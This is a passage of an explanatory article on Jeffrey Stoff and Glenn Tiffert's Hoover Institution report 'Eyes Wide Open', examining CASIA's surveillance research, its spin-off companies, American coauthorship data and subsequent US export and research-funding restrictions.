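# "Eyes Wide Open": Jeffrey Stoff and Glenn Tiffert's report on research collaboration with China

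## What is the report, and what did it find out about the institute it studied?

*Eyes Wide Open*, by Jeffrey Stoff and Glenn Tiffert, is a case study of the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), in Beijing, and its ties with American scientists. The Hoover Institution, a public policy think tank at Stanford University, published it in December 2021. CASIA's researchers map the human brain and publish respected work in artificial intelligence. They also develop facial, iris and gait recognition for the Chinese police. Stoff and Tiffert ask what a foreign university should find out about such a partner, and they answer largely from what CASIA and its companies had put on their own websites.

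Stoff spent eighteen years in the US government as an analyst of critical technology. Tiffert is a historian of modern China at the Hoover Institution. He came to the subject after collecting evidence that the Chinese authorities were censoring the historical record, when an acquaintance told him to meet Stoff. Their first joint work was a chapter of *Global Engagement*, a report that Hoover published in 2020, while Stoff was still at the Defense Department. The chapter covered the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven Chinese universities whose main mission is to support defence research. Using articles from 2013 to early 2019, they identified more than 250 collaborations between American institutions and these universities, and they argued that such work harms the United States because China is a military rival.

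In *Eyes Wide Open*, Stoff and Tiffert turned from the army to the police. Stoff told the news site The Wire China that he left government in August 2021 and wanted to continue the same kind of survey on public security and mass surveillance (Barboza, 2022, *Jeff Stoff & Glenn Tiffert on Why the U.S. Needs to Do Its Homework*). The people at risk are now Chinese citizens, above all the Uighurs and other Muslim minorities of Xinjiang, in the far west, where the state has interned at least a million people, according to Stoff and Tiffert. The speakers at the Hoover Institution's *Eyes Wide Open* launch event on 15 December 2021 accordingly included the China director of Human Rights Watch.

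The US government had already restricted trade with companies that equip the Chinese police. Stoff and Tiffert start from the premise that hardly anyone had examined the laboratories where those companies get their technology and the foreigners who work with those laboratories.

### Why a joint paper can pass every check

Suppose an American computer scientist wants to write a paper with CASIA colleagues on recognising faces in video. Export controls are the strongest rules that might apply. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign bodies to which exports of controlled goods, software and technology need a licence. Universities check the list, but in 2021 it did not include CASIA, which Stoff and Tiffert wanted added. The paper would also be unclassified research, which the government generally leaves unrestricted under a presidential directive, National Security Decision Directive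 189 (NSDD-189). Stoff told Barboza that export controls do not apply to such work. He had also seen the Defense Department fund unclassified projects whose American recipients were collaborating with institutions in China's military-industrial base.

Ethics boards at American universities, called institutional review boards, approve research on human subjects, but researchers have to submit their projects to them. A project that only tests an algorithm on existing video may never be submitted. If it is, the board's members may know nothing about the Chinese partner's mission or customers. Once face images or iris scans reach China, they come under Chinese law, and the American side cannot reliably see what happens to them. Stoff and Tiffert cite a Yale geneticist who assumed that his Chinese partners had obtained informed consent from DNA donors; the collaboration helped the state carry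 out genetic surveillance of Uighurs. Biometric research raises a further problem, because much surveillance research aims to defeat the anonymity that ethics boards try to protect.

Misconduct rules cover fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and funders add rules on financial interests. An honest paper with sound data breaks none of these rules, no matter who else a coauthor works for.

So the paper goes ahead legally, and Stoff and Tiffert write that the American institutions in their data may have broken no law. They object that all these rules concern the project, while the danger lies in the partner and what it does with the results. Tiffert told Barboza that universities generally don't examine this systematically and leave it to the individual researcher, who has an interesting problem to solve and perhaps an offer of funding.

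### CASIA and its two faces

CASIA dates from 1956. In 1968 it passed to the China Academy of Space Technology, and for two years it was also the 502 Institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. In 1970 it joined the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a central government body. In 2017 it helped found the country's first school devoted entirely to AI. At the end of 2020 it had 1,062 full-time staff, including 113 professors, along with 663 graduate students and 59 postdoctoral researchers.

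Stoff and Tiffert identified fourteen research divisions and concentrated on one, the National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition (NLPR), which opened in 1984. Pattern recognition means getting a computer to find regularities in images, sound or text, and it is useful both for translating speech and for picking a face out of a crowd. Within NLPR is the Center for Research on Intelligent Perception and Computing (CRIPAC), which describes itself as China's largest institute for biometric identification. CRIPAC maintains separate databases of gaits, faces, irises, fingerprints, palm prints and handwriting. Its researchers work on "re-identification", which means finding the same pedestrian on a second camera whose view does not overlap with the first. They also train software to detect abnormal behaviour in video, in the centre's words "to serve the needs of public security".

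Two other divisions study the brain. Researchers at the Brainnetome Center map it at every scale down to the microscopic to help understand and treat neurological and psychiatric disorders. The center's advisory committee includes neuroscientists from seven countries, including the United States. The Research Center for Brain-inspired Intelligence builds computer models of cognition, and some of its staff have published on object tracking and on drones.

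Stoff and Tiffert call the institute "Janus-faced", after the Roman god who looks both ways. They argue that a foreign partner can't work with an admirable part of CASIA while avoiding an alarming one. "You can't neatly compartmentalize such things," Tiffert told Barboza. Every department answers to the party-state, which can demand its data, and many researchers list both NLPR and a brain centre as their affiliations.

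CASIA's own pages clearly show that the institute does both brain research and surveillance research, and that the staff overlap. The evidence that results from the brain laboratories actually reached the police is much weaker, because it consists only of that overlap. Stoff and Tiffert say they found no direct evidence of surveillance research at the Brainnetome Center, and add that they had not evaluated much of the literature by its members. Shared staff would make it easy to divert results, which is a good reason for a partner to worry. But Tiffert seems to have gone further than the report when he told Barboza that it documents such diversion out of medical research.

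### Prizes, and pages in two languages

Prizes are the plainest evidence of CASIA's work for the police. In December 2019 its iris recognition team won an award in a contest run by the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry. The team had worked with the Beijing police and the Jilin provincial police on the winning entry, a handheld police terminal that reads identity cards, irises, faces and fingerprints. CASIA's centre for intelligent manufacturing won a second prize from the same ministry.

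NLPR's website listed further awards from national and city government. A 2011 award was for video analysis "for Security Surveillance Purposes". A 2013 Beijing patent award was for a method of filtering "sensitive" web pages. Stoff and Tiffert say this method could support internet censorship, but they cite no evidence on whether it did. A 2016 national award went to a project whose title begins with two asterisks, which typically means the government considers the subject sensitive or classified.

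NLPR published this list of awards only in Chinese, and Stoff and Tiffert found other, similar gaps. The Chinese page of NLPR's Robot Vision Group listed two projects with the PLA, from 2010 to 2012, that were missing from the English page. Three of the six research units listed on CRIPAC's Chinese pages were missing from its English ones. They suspect deliberate concealment, "or at minimum a selective lack of openness".

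The PLA projects fit that suspicion well, but the CRIPAC units do not. Judging by their names, the three units missing in English work on AI innovation, the theory of perception and bio-inspired computing, while the Biometrics and Security Research Group did appear in English. "Eyes Wide Open" also took the remark about serving the needs of public security from an English page. An institute that neglected its translations might leave much the same gaps. The report's practical advice holds either way, since a university that reads only the English pages will miss things it would want to know.

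### Five companies

CASIA also turns its research into businesses. Stoff and Tiffert list 38 companies in which CASIA's investment arm held a stake and profile five firms with close ties to NLPR. CRIPAC describes four of the five as its "industry incubators". The fifth, ViSystem, is a subsidiary of Hisign, a larger biometrics company. Tan Tieniu, the computer scientist who then directed CRIPAC, appears repeatedly in the profiles. The table shows what Stoff and Tiffert found in 2021.

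| Company | Main product | Tie to CASIA | Tie to the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vistek | Video analysis that notes a pedestrian's gender, age range, hair length and clothing | Technology from CRIPAC; Tan a key inventor | Claims anti-terrorism use of its products in Xinjiang |
| IrisKing | Iris recognition | CASIA founded it; Tan its chairman | Reports an iris system with a capacity of 10 million for the Zhengzhou police |
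| IriStar | Iris and face recognition at long distance | Chief executive also a professor at NLPR; Tan an inventor | Product certificate from an institute of the police ministry |
| Watrix | Gait recognition | Founder a former student of Tan's at NLPR; CASIA and Tan shareholders | Sells a tracking product to police departments |
| ViSystem | Video forensics for criminal investigation | CASIA a shareholder, size of stake unknown | Joint laboratory with CASIA and two police forensic centres since 2013 |

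Watrix is the clearest example of the laboratory's research reaching the police. Huang Yongzhen earned his degree under Tan at NLPR, worked as a researcher at CRIPAC and founded the company in 2016. According to a Chinese business information portal, Huang owned 20.6% of Watrix, the computer maker Lenovo 16.5%, Tan 6.6% and CASIA, through its investment arm, 3.8%. CASIA and Tan, its best-known scientist, therefore both stood to gain from the company's sales.

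Watrix sells software that recognises people by their posture and walk. Cameras can record a person's gait from far away and from behind, whereas face recognition requires a fairly close view of an uncovered face. In October 2018 the company launched a product for police departments. It said the product could identify a suspect up to 50 metres away, from any angle, by day or night, with the face covered and "without the suspect being aware". It claimed an accuracy of 94%.

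Stoff and Tiffert made no technical assessment of this or any other product. The 94% is hard to interpret without knowing how many people the software had to choose among, and whether they were walking through a laboratory or a railway station. If the figure meant that six in every hundred identifications are wrong, a system that checked 10,000 passers-by would misidentify 600 of them. A poor system may be worse than a good one for the people the police stop as a result.

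Most of what "Eyes Wide Open" reports about the five firms comes from their own marketing, and a company that wants police contracts has good reason to exaggerate its reach. Some facts have better support. China Police Net, a portal run by the police ministry, reported the founding of ViSystem's joint laboratory, and the Watrix shareholdings come from the business portal. Vistek is the only one of the five that explicitly states its products are in use in Xinjiang, and the only source for that claim is Vistek itself. Its site had no English version, and the Chinese text consisted of screenshots, which search engines cannot easily index. The site became unreachable from the United States while Stoff and Tiffert were writing.

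The companies also claimed to have American partners, including Intel and Qualcomm. Stoff and Tiffert say they did not try to verify these claims. IrisKing named Qualcomm, and Vistek named a research institute in Beijing that Intel and CASIA had set up in 2012. Intel itself had announced the institute, so its link with CASIA is real, but that doesn't show that Intel had any dealings with Vistek.

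### Tan Tieniu

Tan's career is Stoff and Tiffert's best example for their claim that the same people do both kinds of work. According to his official biography at Nanjing University, he took a master's degree and a doctorate at Imperial College London, worked at the University of Reading, and joined CASIA in 1998. He later directed both the institute and NLPR and became a vice president of the Academy. (Stoff called him a founder of CASIA in the interview, which must be a slip, because the institute was founded before he was born.) He is a recognised authority on computer vision, an International Fellow of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering and a past president of the Biometrics Council of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body.

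Tan also led a project from 2012 to 2016 on processing social data for public security. He was chairman, inventor, scientist or shareholder at four of the five companies. Stoff and Tiffert found no mention of these roles in the CVs and faculty pages they checked, so a foreign colleague who looked him up there would not have learned of them. Barboza asked CASIA and Tan for comment, but neither had responded when the interview appeared on 9 January 2022.

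In December 2016 Tan became a deputy director of the Liaison Office, which represents the central government in Hong Kong. Stoff and Tiffert find it "telling" that Beijing sent a surveillance expert there between two waves of pro-democracy protest. Their inference rests on his CV, and the few public details about his duties do little to support it. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported in 2022, in *Top role in Nanjing University awaits Liaison Office figure*, that he was in charge of education, technology and contacts with leaders of the pro-establishment camp.

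The US Treasury sanctioned Tan in July 2021 over the crackdown in Hong Kong. Martina and Brunnstrom reported for Reuters that it named seven people that day, all deputy directors of the Liaison Office. The Treasury therefore seems to have sanctioned Tan because of his post there, not his research. A university would be wrong to treat the sanctions as an official judgment of CASIA.

He has since left Hong Kong and become secretary of Nanjing University's Communist Party committee. He still held that post in August 2026, when he lectured on AI to officials in Beijing, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *TAN Tieniu Delivers Academic Lecture at Ministry of Water Resources* (2026). In March 2026 the World Data Organization, a new body in Beijing with more than 200 members from over 40 countries, elected him the first chairman of its council, according to the academy's *CAS Member TAN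 Tieniu Elected as the First Chairman of the Council* (2026).

In July 2026 the national emergency behind part of the Hong Kong sanctions programme expired, and the Treasury dropped 9 of the 48 people it had sanctioned and moved the other 39 to a list with fewer restrictions, by the count of the Office of Rep. McGovern (2026), a member of Congress. Tan is among the 39. His entry in OFAC's *Hong Kong-related Designations Updates and Removals* (2026), a notice from the Treasury's sanctions office, still blocks his property and prohibits all transactions with him except the import of goods.

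## What do the publication records show, and what can they not show?

CASIA's websites and its companies' marketing show who buys the institute's technology. To identify its scientists' coauthors, Stoff and Tiffert collected database records for more than 1,200 publications from 2014 to 2020. A record typically holds a paper's title, authors, employers, journal, funders, keywords and abstract. The records establish that Americans coauthored hundreds of papers with CASIA, and that CASIA also published with the Chinese police and military. They are much weaker evidence that the American work helped the police. About one joint paper in fifteen concerned surveillance or biometrics, and Stoff and Tiffert did not trace any of them to a police product.

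### How they built the two sets

The first set of records comes from China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large Chinese online database of research. In January 2021 Stoff and Tiffert retrieved 493 articles from it with at least one CASIA author. An institution may appear in such records under several names, so they standardised the names in a spreadsheet. They then checked who employed the coauthors, who paid for the research and who ran the journals. They also screened titles, keywords and abstracts for subjects such as video surveillance and iris recognition.

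Chinese authors often name only their laboratory, which can hide a military connection. For instance, two articles had coauthors from a Key Laboratory of Science and Technology on Aerospace Flight Dynamics and named no parent organisation. Stoff and Tiffert found through a web search that Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, had founded the laboratory jointly with an aerospace control centre. A university that only checked the laboratory's name against the Entity List could easily have missed the connection.

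Texas A&M University supplied the second set from Dimensions, an international publications database. The set contained 744 publications from the same seven years that listed both CASIA and an American institution. A further search of the abstracts used thirteen terms. Four concern identifying people ("biometrics", "facial recognition", "iris recognition" and "gait recognition"), five concern watching them ("surveillance", "video surveillance", "person detection", "pose estimation" and "target tracking"), and four concern places ("landmark", "localization", "place recognition" and "location awareness"). Stoff and Tiffert then read a sample of the papers closely.

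Stoff and Tiffert made no technical assessment of the research in either set, so they can't tell whether a method worked outside the laboratory or whether the police could have used it. The CNKI set seems small, at about 70 articles a year from an institute with more than a thousand staff. They call it a sample but don't say what share of CASIA's Chinese output it covers, so any percentage of its 493 articles is a rough guide to that output at best.

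### Nineteen articles linked to the police

Stoff and Tiffert picked out 19 of the 493 articles, about 4%, as research that "clearly supports" public security and surveillance. They list every title with the reason for including it, which makes the claim easy to test. Sorted by subject, the 19 look like this:

| Subject | Articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying or watching people | 10 | Iris images, head pose, fingerprints, crowd counting |
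| Police forensics | 4 | DNA analysis software, video evidence, doctored images |
| Something else | 5 | Birds' nests on railway wires, lung images, a fluorescent dye |

Most of the first ten are convincing. The police ministry helped fund the crowd-counting article. Tan Tieniu and a coauthor at the ministry's university wrote the survey of head pose estimation, or working out which way a person is facing. The forensic articles plainly help the police too, though police forces everywhere do forensic work. The DNA software is more worrying than the rest, because the Chinese authorities have coerced people in Xinjiang into giving DNA. Its coauthors included staff of the ministry's Institute of Forensic Science, which the US Commerce Department put on the Entity List in 2020 over human rights abuses.

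One of the last five articles is about software that spots birds' nests on the overhead wires of railways. Stoff and Tiffert counted it because some coauthors worked at a centre in Guangdong that monitors "smart city" infrastructure, and because the software was trained on data collected by equipment on high-speed trains. Two are about aligning lung images, and their coauthors worked at the PLA's general hospital and at a company spun off from an institute of the police ministry. The article on the dye appeared in a journal of nuclear medicine, and its coauthors worked at military and paramilitary police hospitals. The fifth, on brain-like deep learning, had a coauthor at the telecoms company Huawei.

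A university could learn something about CASIA's contacts from these five articles, but they are poor evidence of surveillance research. Without them, the count falls to 14, about 3% of the set.

Flagging papers by institution catches some that a search by subject would miss. One of the four forensic articles is about removing noise from three-dimensional scans of "linear traces". That sounds like pure geometry, but the forensic purpose is clear from the coauthors at the Institute of Forensic Science and the forensic journal that published it. But a police force or an army also employs doctors and engineers whose work has nothing to do with watching people, and this method doesn't distinguish their papers from the others.

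### Seventy-two articles with defence ties

Stoff and Tiffert found ties to defence research in 72 articles, about 15% of the CNKI set. Of these, 21 had coauthors from the PLA, 15 from the Seven Sons and 9 from state-owned defence conglomerates. Fourteen credited defence funding, 4 had coauthors from an aerospace university in Nanchang, and 3 had coauthors from the laser fusion centre of China's nuclear weapons complex. These groups add up to 66, and an article can belong to more than one, so at least six of the 72 articles have no stated reason for being counted.

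Some of this evidence is strong. A 2020 article on strategy for groups of autonomous agents discusses "intelligent missile swarms" and drone swarms. A national defence research programme funded it, and every author worked at CASIA, so in this case the institute was doing military research itself. The evidence is weaker where the PLA coauthors work at military hospitals and medical schools, which account for 6 of the 23 pairings of an article with a PLA body. The National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's leading technical university, accounts for 8.

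### The papers with American coauthors

The 744 papers in the Dimensions set involve 224 American institutions. Medical papers are by far the largest identifiable group. In 289 papers, or 39%, the authors credit funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Only 48, or 6.5%, concern surveillance or biometrics. Researchers from ten American technology companies co-wrote 25 papers, usually with university scientists, and Tan co-wrote ten.

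Stoff told Barboza that the NIH-funded research was probably sound and worth paying for, but he was bothered that more than 80% of those papers carried an affiliation with NLPR, the laboratory at the centre of CASIA's surveillance work. However, if more than 230 medical and neuroscience papers carry NLPR's name, nearly five times the number on surveillance, the affiliation is a weaker warning sign, because readers can infer little about a paper's purpose from the name alone.

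Tiffert cited the figure of 224 institutions to Barboza as proof that the problem was systemic, but it includes every American institution on any of the 744 papers, including those on brain research. A better measure would be the number of institutions on the 48 surveillance papers. Stoff and Tiffert don't give that number, and readers can't work it out from the report because they chose not to name the institutions.

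Their appendix on defence also lists sixteen Chinese bodies with defence ties whose researchers appear on papers with both CASIA and American authors. The total, 192, counts each paper once for every listed body involved, so it may exceed the number of separate papers. If an American and a CASIA scientist publish with colleagues at both Beihang University and Xidian University, that paper adds two to the total. Xidian has the most papers, 38, so the number of separate papers must be between 38 and 192, or between 5% and 26% of the set.

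These bodies also differ in kind. The National University of Defense Technology belongs to the PLA and accounts for 23 pairings. Xidian and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, which are civilian universities with defence ties, together account for 59. At least 18 more involve military hospitals and medical institutes. An American neurologist whose paper includes patients from a PLA hospital would be counted in the same total as an engineer working with a missile laboratory.

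### What the keywords catch and miss

The count of 48 surveillance papers depends on the thirteen search terms, some of which have ordinary medical meanings. Brain researchers use anatomical "landmarks" to line up one scan with another, "localization" can mean finding the source of a patient's seizures, and "surveillance" can mean tracking a disease. Because the set contains so much neuroscience, the 48 may well include a few papers that use the terms in these medical senses. Stoff and Tiffert don't say whether they checked for them.

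The search could also miss a lot. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, took a more systematic approach. They trained software to recognise the research task described in a paper's title and abstract, and settled on six tasks relevant to watching people:

- face recognition
- person re-identification across cameras
- action recognition
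- emotion recognition
- crowd counting
- detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system

Only the first has a direct counterpart among the thirteen terms, and the wording differs. Computer scientists commonly write "face recognition", which a literal search for "facial recognition" would miss. Re-identification is a stranger omission, since it is one of CRIPAC's own research topics. Acharya and colleagues found that the number of papers published on it worldwide rose from 150 in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019, and that Chinese research accounted for 56% of the total over those years. The search would still catch some of these papers because their abstracts also mention surveillance, but it would miss others.

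English-language records may also understate how much of CASIA's work concerns surveillance, as Stoff and Tiffert warn. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* that Chinese police and military researchers publish the overwhelming majority of their AI work in Chinese. This possible undercount is a good reason not to judge the institute by its American collaborations, but it doesn't make those collaborations more sinister.

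### Four papers up close

Stoff and Tiffert describe four joint papers in some detail. The most obviously relevant, from 2019, presents ISEE, a platform for analysing video from large networks of cameras. ISEE detects and follows pedestrians, recognises them again on other cameras and can label them with 72 visual attributes. Its stated purpose is to spare people the work of watching the screens. Tan and colleagues from CRIPAC wrote the paper with researchers at an American university. Another 2019 paper is about tracking several similar-looking people or vehicles as they cross paths in a crowd, which its authors call "crucial for visual surveillance and human-computer interaction".

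The third paper, *Learning Structured Ordinal Measures for Video based Face Recognition*, is about recognising faces in video. An early version (He, Tan and colleagues, 2015) starts from the problem of searching the huge number of clips on video-sharing websites. The method reduces each face to a short string of ones and zeros, so that a computer can store and compare faces with little memory and processing. On a collection of YouTube clips of celebrities, it needed only 64 digits per face and a fifth of the face images. It could help a website sort its clips or a police force search camera footage. Stoff and Tiffert write that the paper also covers pedestrians and vehicles. They may have mixed it up with the fourth paper, which lists "pedestrian, vehicle, and face" as targets for future detection work.

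The fourth paper, *Single-Shot Refinement Neural Network for Object Detection* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2017), shows most clearly why a reviewer would see nothing wrong. Three of its authors worked at NLPR and two at GE Global Research, the research arm of General Electric.

Object detection means drawing a box around each thing in a picture and naming it. Programmers at the time could choose between two designs. A two-stage detector first picks out promising regions and then classifies them, which is accurate but slow. A one-stage detector places thousands of preset boxes over the picture and classifies them all in a single pass. This is faster but less accurate, partly because nearly all of the boxes contain only background.

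Zhang and colleagues combined the two designs in one network, RefineDet. For a picture 512 pixels square, it starts with 16,320 boxes. The first part of the network estimates whether each box contains an object of any kind. It discards boxes whose confidence score for holding only background is above 0.99, and shifts and resizes the others to fit better. The second part takes these corrected boxes, classifies the object in each and adjusts the box once more. A connecting block passes the first part's results to the second, along with information about the wider scene.

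They tested RefineDet on public collections of labelled photographs. On one with 20 kinds of object, it scored 80.0% for accuracy while processing about 40 small pictures a second on a single graphics card, which is fast enough for live video. They then removed parts of the design in turn to measure their effect. Accuracy fell by half a point without the step that discards background boxes. Also removing the first correction of the boxes lowered it by another 2.2 points, and removing the connecting block lowered it by 1.1 more.

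An ethics board would find little to discuss here. The researchers collected no data from human subjects, and they put their code and trained models online for anyone to use. The plan to detect pedestrians and faces is the only hint of surveillance, and a company building driverless cars would want to detect pedestrians too. Stoff and Tiffert concede that none of the four papers raises "red flags" when "stripped of their context". They object that people in the same laboratory serve the police, who can use the results.

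The argument is reasonable, but it has little to do with what is in the paper and would apply equally to anything else the same people wrote. RefineDet is free to download, so the Chinese police could have used it even if no CASIA scientist had worked on it, provided somebody else had published it. Any benefit CASIA got from GE in particular would have to be skill, contacts, prestige or an earlier result, and publication records don't measure any of these.

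In the early versions of the face recognition and object detection papers, neither abstract contains any of the thirteen search terms. Either the published abstracts differ, or Stoff and Tiffert found these papers another way, in which case the set includes relevant papers that the search did not return.

### Compared with what?

Stoff called CASIA a "poster child" for due diligence when he spoke to Barboza. That fairly describes its role as a case study, but it means CASIA's results can't represent Chinese institutes in general. Stoff and Tiffert also didn't run the same searches on a less troubling Chinese institute or a computer vision laboratory in the United States for comparison, so it's hard to know whether 48 papers out of 744 is a lot.

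Acharya and colleagues estimate that about 14,000 of the 260,000 computer vision papers published worldwide from 2015 to 2019, or 5.5%, concerned their six surveillance tasks. In 2019 the share was 6% in China, 4% in the United States and between 7% and 8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. CASIA's 6.5% falls within this range, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the search terms differ and the 744 papers include hundreds on medicine. Excluding the 289 papers with NIH funding raises CASIA's share to at most 10.5%, though the remaining papers still aren't all on computer vision. The figures therefore neither show nor rule out that CASIA's American coauthors were unusually drawn to surveillance.

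A broader definition gives a very different picture of the field. A 2025 study in *Nature* by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues covered more than 19,000 computer vision papers and more than 23,000 patents, according to *Big Brother IS watching you!*, a Scimex press summary. According to a Nature Asia press release, the number of papers feeding into surveillance patents grew fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, and the United States and China produced far more of them than any other country. In a random sample, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people. The researchers also noticed that authors tend to obscure this, for example by calling people "objects".

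The gap between 5.5% and 90% comes largely from what each team counted. Acharya and colleagues left out general-purpose tasks such as object detection, so they would not count a paper like the one on RefineDet as surveillance research. Kalluri and colleagues were interested in any data about people, including the data produced by a detector that finds pedestrians.

If so much of computer vision feeds surveillance, in America as well as in China, a paper's subject is a weak reason to single out CASIA. An American university that refused to work on face recognition with CASIA but continued that work at home would be objecting to CASIA itself, and should say so. The better reason is CASIA's customers, which include police bodies of a state that has interned Uighurs on a vast scale. The evidence linking CASIA to the police comes mostly from the prizes, the companies and the Chinese-language articles,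 and the 744 American papers add little to it.

Patents might also help settle whether any of the American work reached the police. One could search the patents of Watrix, IrisKing and the other three companies for citations of the 744 papers. A citation would be a more direct link than a shared employer, though it would not prove that a product used the research. Stoff and Tiffert did not try this. The one case of diversion they cite, the Yale geneticist's work with Chinese partners, did not involve CASIA.

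## What did the report recommend, and what has been done?

Stoff and Tiffert made four recommendations, none of which depends on proof that a particular joint paper helped the police. They wanted the government to restrict exports to CASIA and its companies, funding agencies to refuse money to scientists who work with such bodies, universities to widen their ethics reviews, and independent organisations to share what they learn about Chinese partners. By October 2026 the US government had done the most about research funding, though mostly for military reasons. The clearest sign of the influence of *Eyes Wide Open* itself is a proposal to restrict exports to the five companies.

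### Export controls

Stoff and Tiffert asked the Commerce Department to put CASIA, its laboratories, the five companies and ViSystem's parent, Hisign, on the Entity List with a "presumption of denial". A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds names to the list by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. To add a name, they need reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the entity is acting or might act against US national security or foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 8 Entities to the Entity List* (2024) explains that the department treats human rights abuses as contrary to US foreign policy, so CASIA could qualify without any link to the army.

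Exporters need a licence to supply a listed body, and a presumption of denial means that officials will refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. An American chipmaker could then no longer freely sell Watrix the processors for its gait recognition systems. Stoff and Tiffert had such parts in mind, as well as sensors.

Joint research would largely continue, because the regulations don't cover published work. CASIA's scientists could still write a paper like the RefineDet one with colleagues at General Electric and put the code online, but the Americans would need a licence to send them equipment or unpublished controlled software. The list also doesn't stop an American company from buying a listed firm's products, so Stoff and Tiffert separately urged companies not to import them.

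Several bodies that the department did add are easy to confuse with CASIA. In June 2022 it listed the Shenyang Institute of Automation, as George Mason University (2022) told its researchers. That institute also belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences but is in a different city. Two months later the department added the 502 Research Institute of the China Academy of Space Technology, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Entities to Entity List* (2022). CASIA carried the number 502 for two years before 1970, but the two institutes are now separate. The bureau's *Additions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024) added the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics and several of the academy's quantum and microelectronics laboratories.

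None of these additions covers CASIA or the five companies. The department lists the Academy's institutes one by one, so an exporter has to search the current list for an institute's exact name.

The December 2024 additions were closer to Stoff and Tiffert's subject. The department listed two Chinese companies over surveillance and policing: the camera maker Zhejiang Uniview and Beijing Zhongdun Security Technology Group. Zhongdun appears under a slightly different name in the report's table of 19 police-linked articles, as a commercial spin-off of the police ministry's First Institute. Its staff helped write the two articles on aligning lung images. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave support for police abuses as its reason and didn't mention CASIA.

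An undated document on the website of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposes adding five companies profiled in the report to the Entity List, which is kept by the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS). The document, *Five Companies Affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences Institute of Automation*, consists of shortened versions of Stoff and Tiffert's profiles. It credits the Hoover report but dates it November 2021, a month before publication, so its writer may have worked from an advance copy. It doesn't name a sender or a recipient.

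The proposal is narrower than the original recommendation. It leaves out CASIA and mentions Hisign only as ViSystem's parent. The narrower scope makes it easier to defend, because the companies advertise their sales to the police, whereas CASIA also does medical research. But it would barely affect the laboratories, which were Stoff and Tiffert's main interest.

### Research money

The second recommendation was that universities review their ties with CASIA and that federal agencies withhold funds to give them a reason to do so. In their opening summary, Stoff and Tiffert said agencies should deny money to projects that involve a partner who supports mass surveillance, but in their conclusion they said agencies should deny it to the principal investigators, the scientists who lead projects. Suppose a neurologist has a federal grant to study strokes and writes an unrelated, unfunded paper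 with CASIA. She would keep her grant under a rule about projects but could lose it under a rule about investigators.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party later investigated research funded by the Defense Department. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) counted about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged the department's support and had Chinese collaborators. More than 700 involved organisations affiliated with China's defence research and industry. The department often let researchers work with organisations on the Entity List and other restricted lists, as long as the work was fundamental research, the kind scientists normally publish.

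The committee counted affiliations, as Stoff and Tiffert had done, so its totals have the same weakness. But it also obtained a Chinese account of the benefits of collaboration, which Stoff and Tiffert lacked for CASIA. A document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering describes a twelve-year partnership between a Chinese institution and an American professor who had worked on Pentagon-funded research. According to the document, the partnership led to new materials for advanced weapons. An institution has reason to exaggerate its successes in such a document, but this is still better evidence of military benefit than co-authorship.

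The Select Committee on the CCP found multiple cases of Pentagon-funded research with organizations that take part in mass surveillance. Nearly four years after *Eyes Wide Open* raised the issue, the committee also found that the Pentagon had no clear policy on foreign partners who pose ethical or human rights risks.

The Pentagon responded to the committee with a memo from Under Secretary Emil Michael on how to assess the damage, according to Lokmat Times' *Pentagon tightens research security after probe flags China-linked collaborations*. A firmer restriction took effect in October 2025, at the start of fiscal year 2026. According to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, the Pentagon may no longer fund fundamental research involving any institution on its Section 1286 list, which is named after a section of the defence act for 2019. Congress had tightened the rules again in the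 act for 2025, before the committee published its findings, so they can't explain the whole change.

By July 2026 the list had grown to 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. It is unclear whether it covers CASIA. In the University of Southern California's copy, *Department of Defense (DoD) 1286 List*, the entry reads "Chinese Academy of Sciences and select affiliates" and is followed by ten names, which include the Shenyang Institute of Automation but not CASIA. The word "select" suggests that the Pentagon means only those ten. But the University of Illinois told its researchers that the Academy itself was now on the list, and CASIA is part of the Academy. A cautious university would ask the Pentagon before spending Pentagon money on work with CASIA.

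The July update certainly affects some of CASIA's usual coauthors. It added Xidian University, the defence-linked institution that Stoff and Tiffert found most often on papers with both CASIA and American authors. An American professor could not use a Pentagon grant for such a paper today.

The Pentagon has also ordered 30 academic institutions to review their existing collaborations with foreign bodies of concern or risk losing federal funding, as Peck (2026) reported for Air Force Times in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*. The reviews led universities to end more than 80 collaborations with Chinese bodies, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the Select Committee on the CCP, which John Moolenaar chairs. The press release doesn't name the Chinese partners, so it's unclear whether CASIA was among them.

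The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American computer science, announced a broader policy in July 2026. It had previously decided such cases one at a time, according to Quaggin's *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (2026). The new policy draws on twelve US lists of restricted parties, Ohio State University told its staff. Lead researchers may not work with a listed body on an NSF-funded project. While the grant lasts, they also may not hold a post at a listed body or accept research support from one. The NSF planned to introduce the policy in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, according to USC's *NSF Announces Upcoming Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* (2026). It was already applying the restrictions in some reviews of proposals and awards, the University of South Alabama reported.

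Following the first recommendation would therefore have more effect now than in 2021. If the NSF's twelve lists include the Entity List, as they probably do, adding CASIA to it would prevent American scientists from spending NSF money on joint papers that export law still allows.

Two bills sponsored by Moolenaar would go further than the agencies' own rules.

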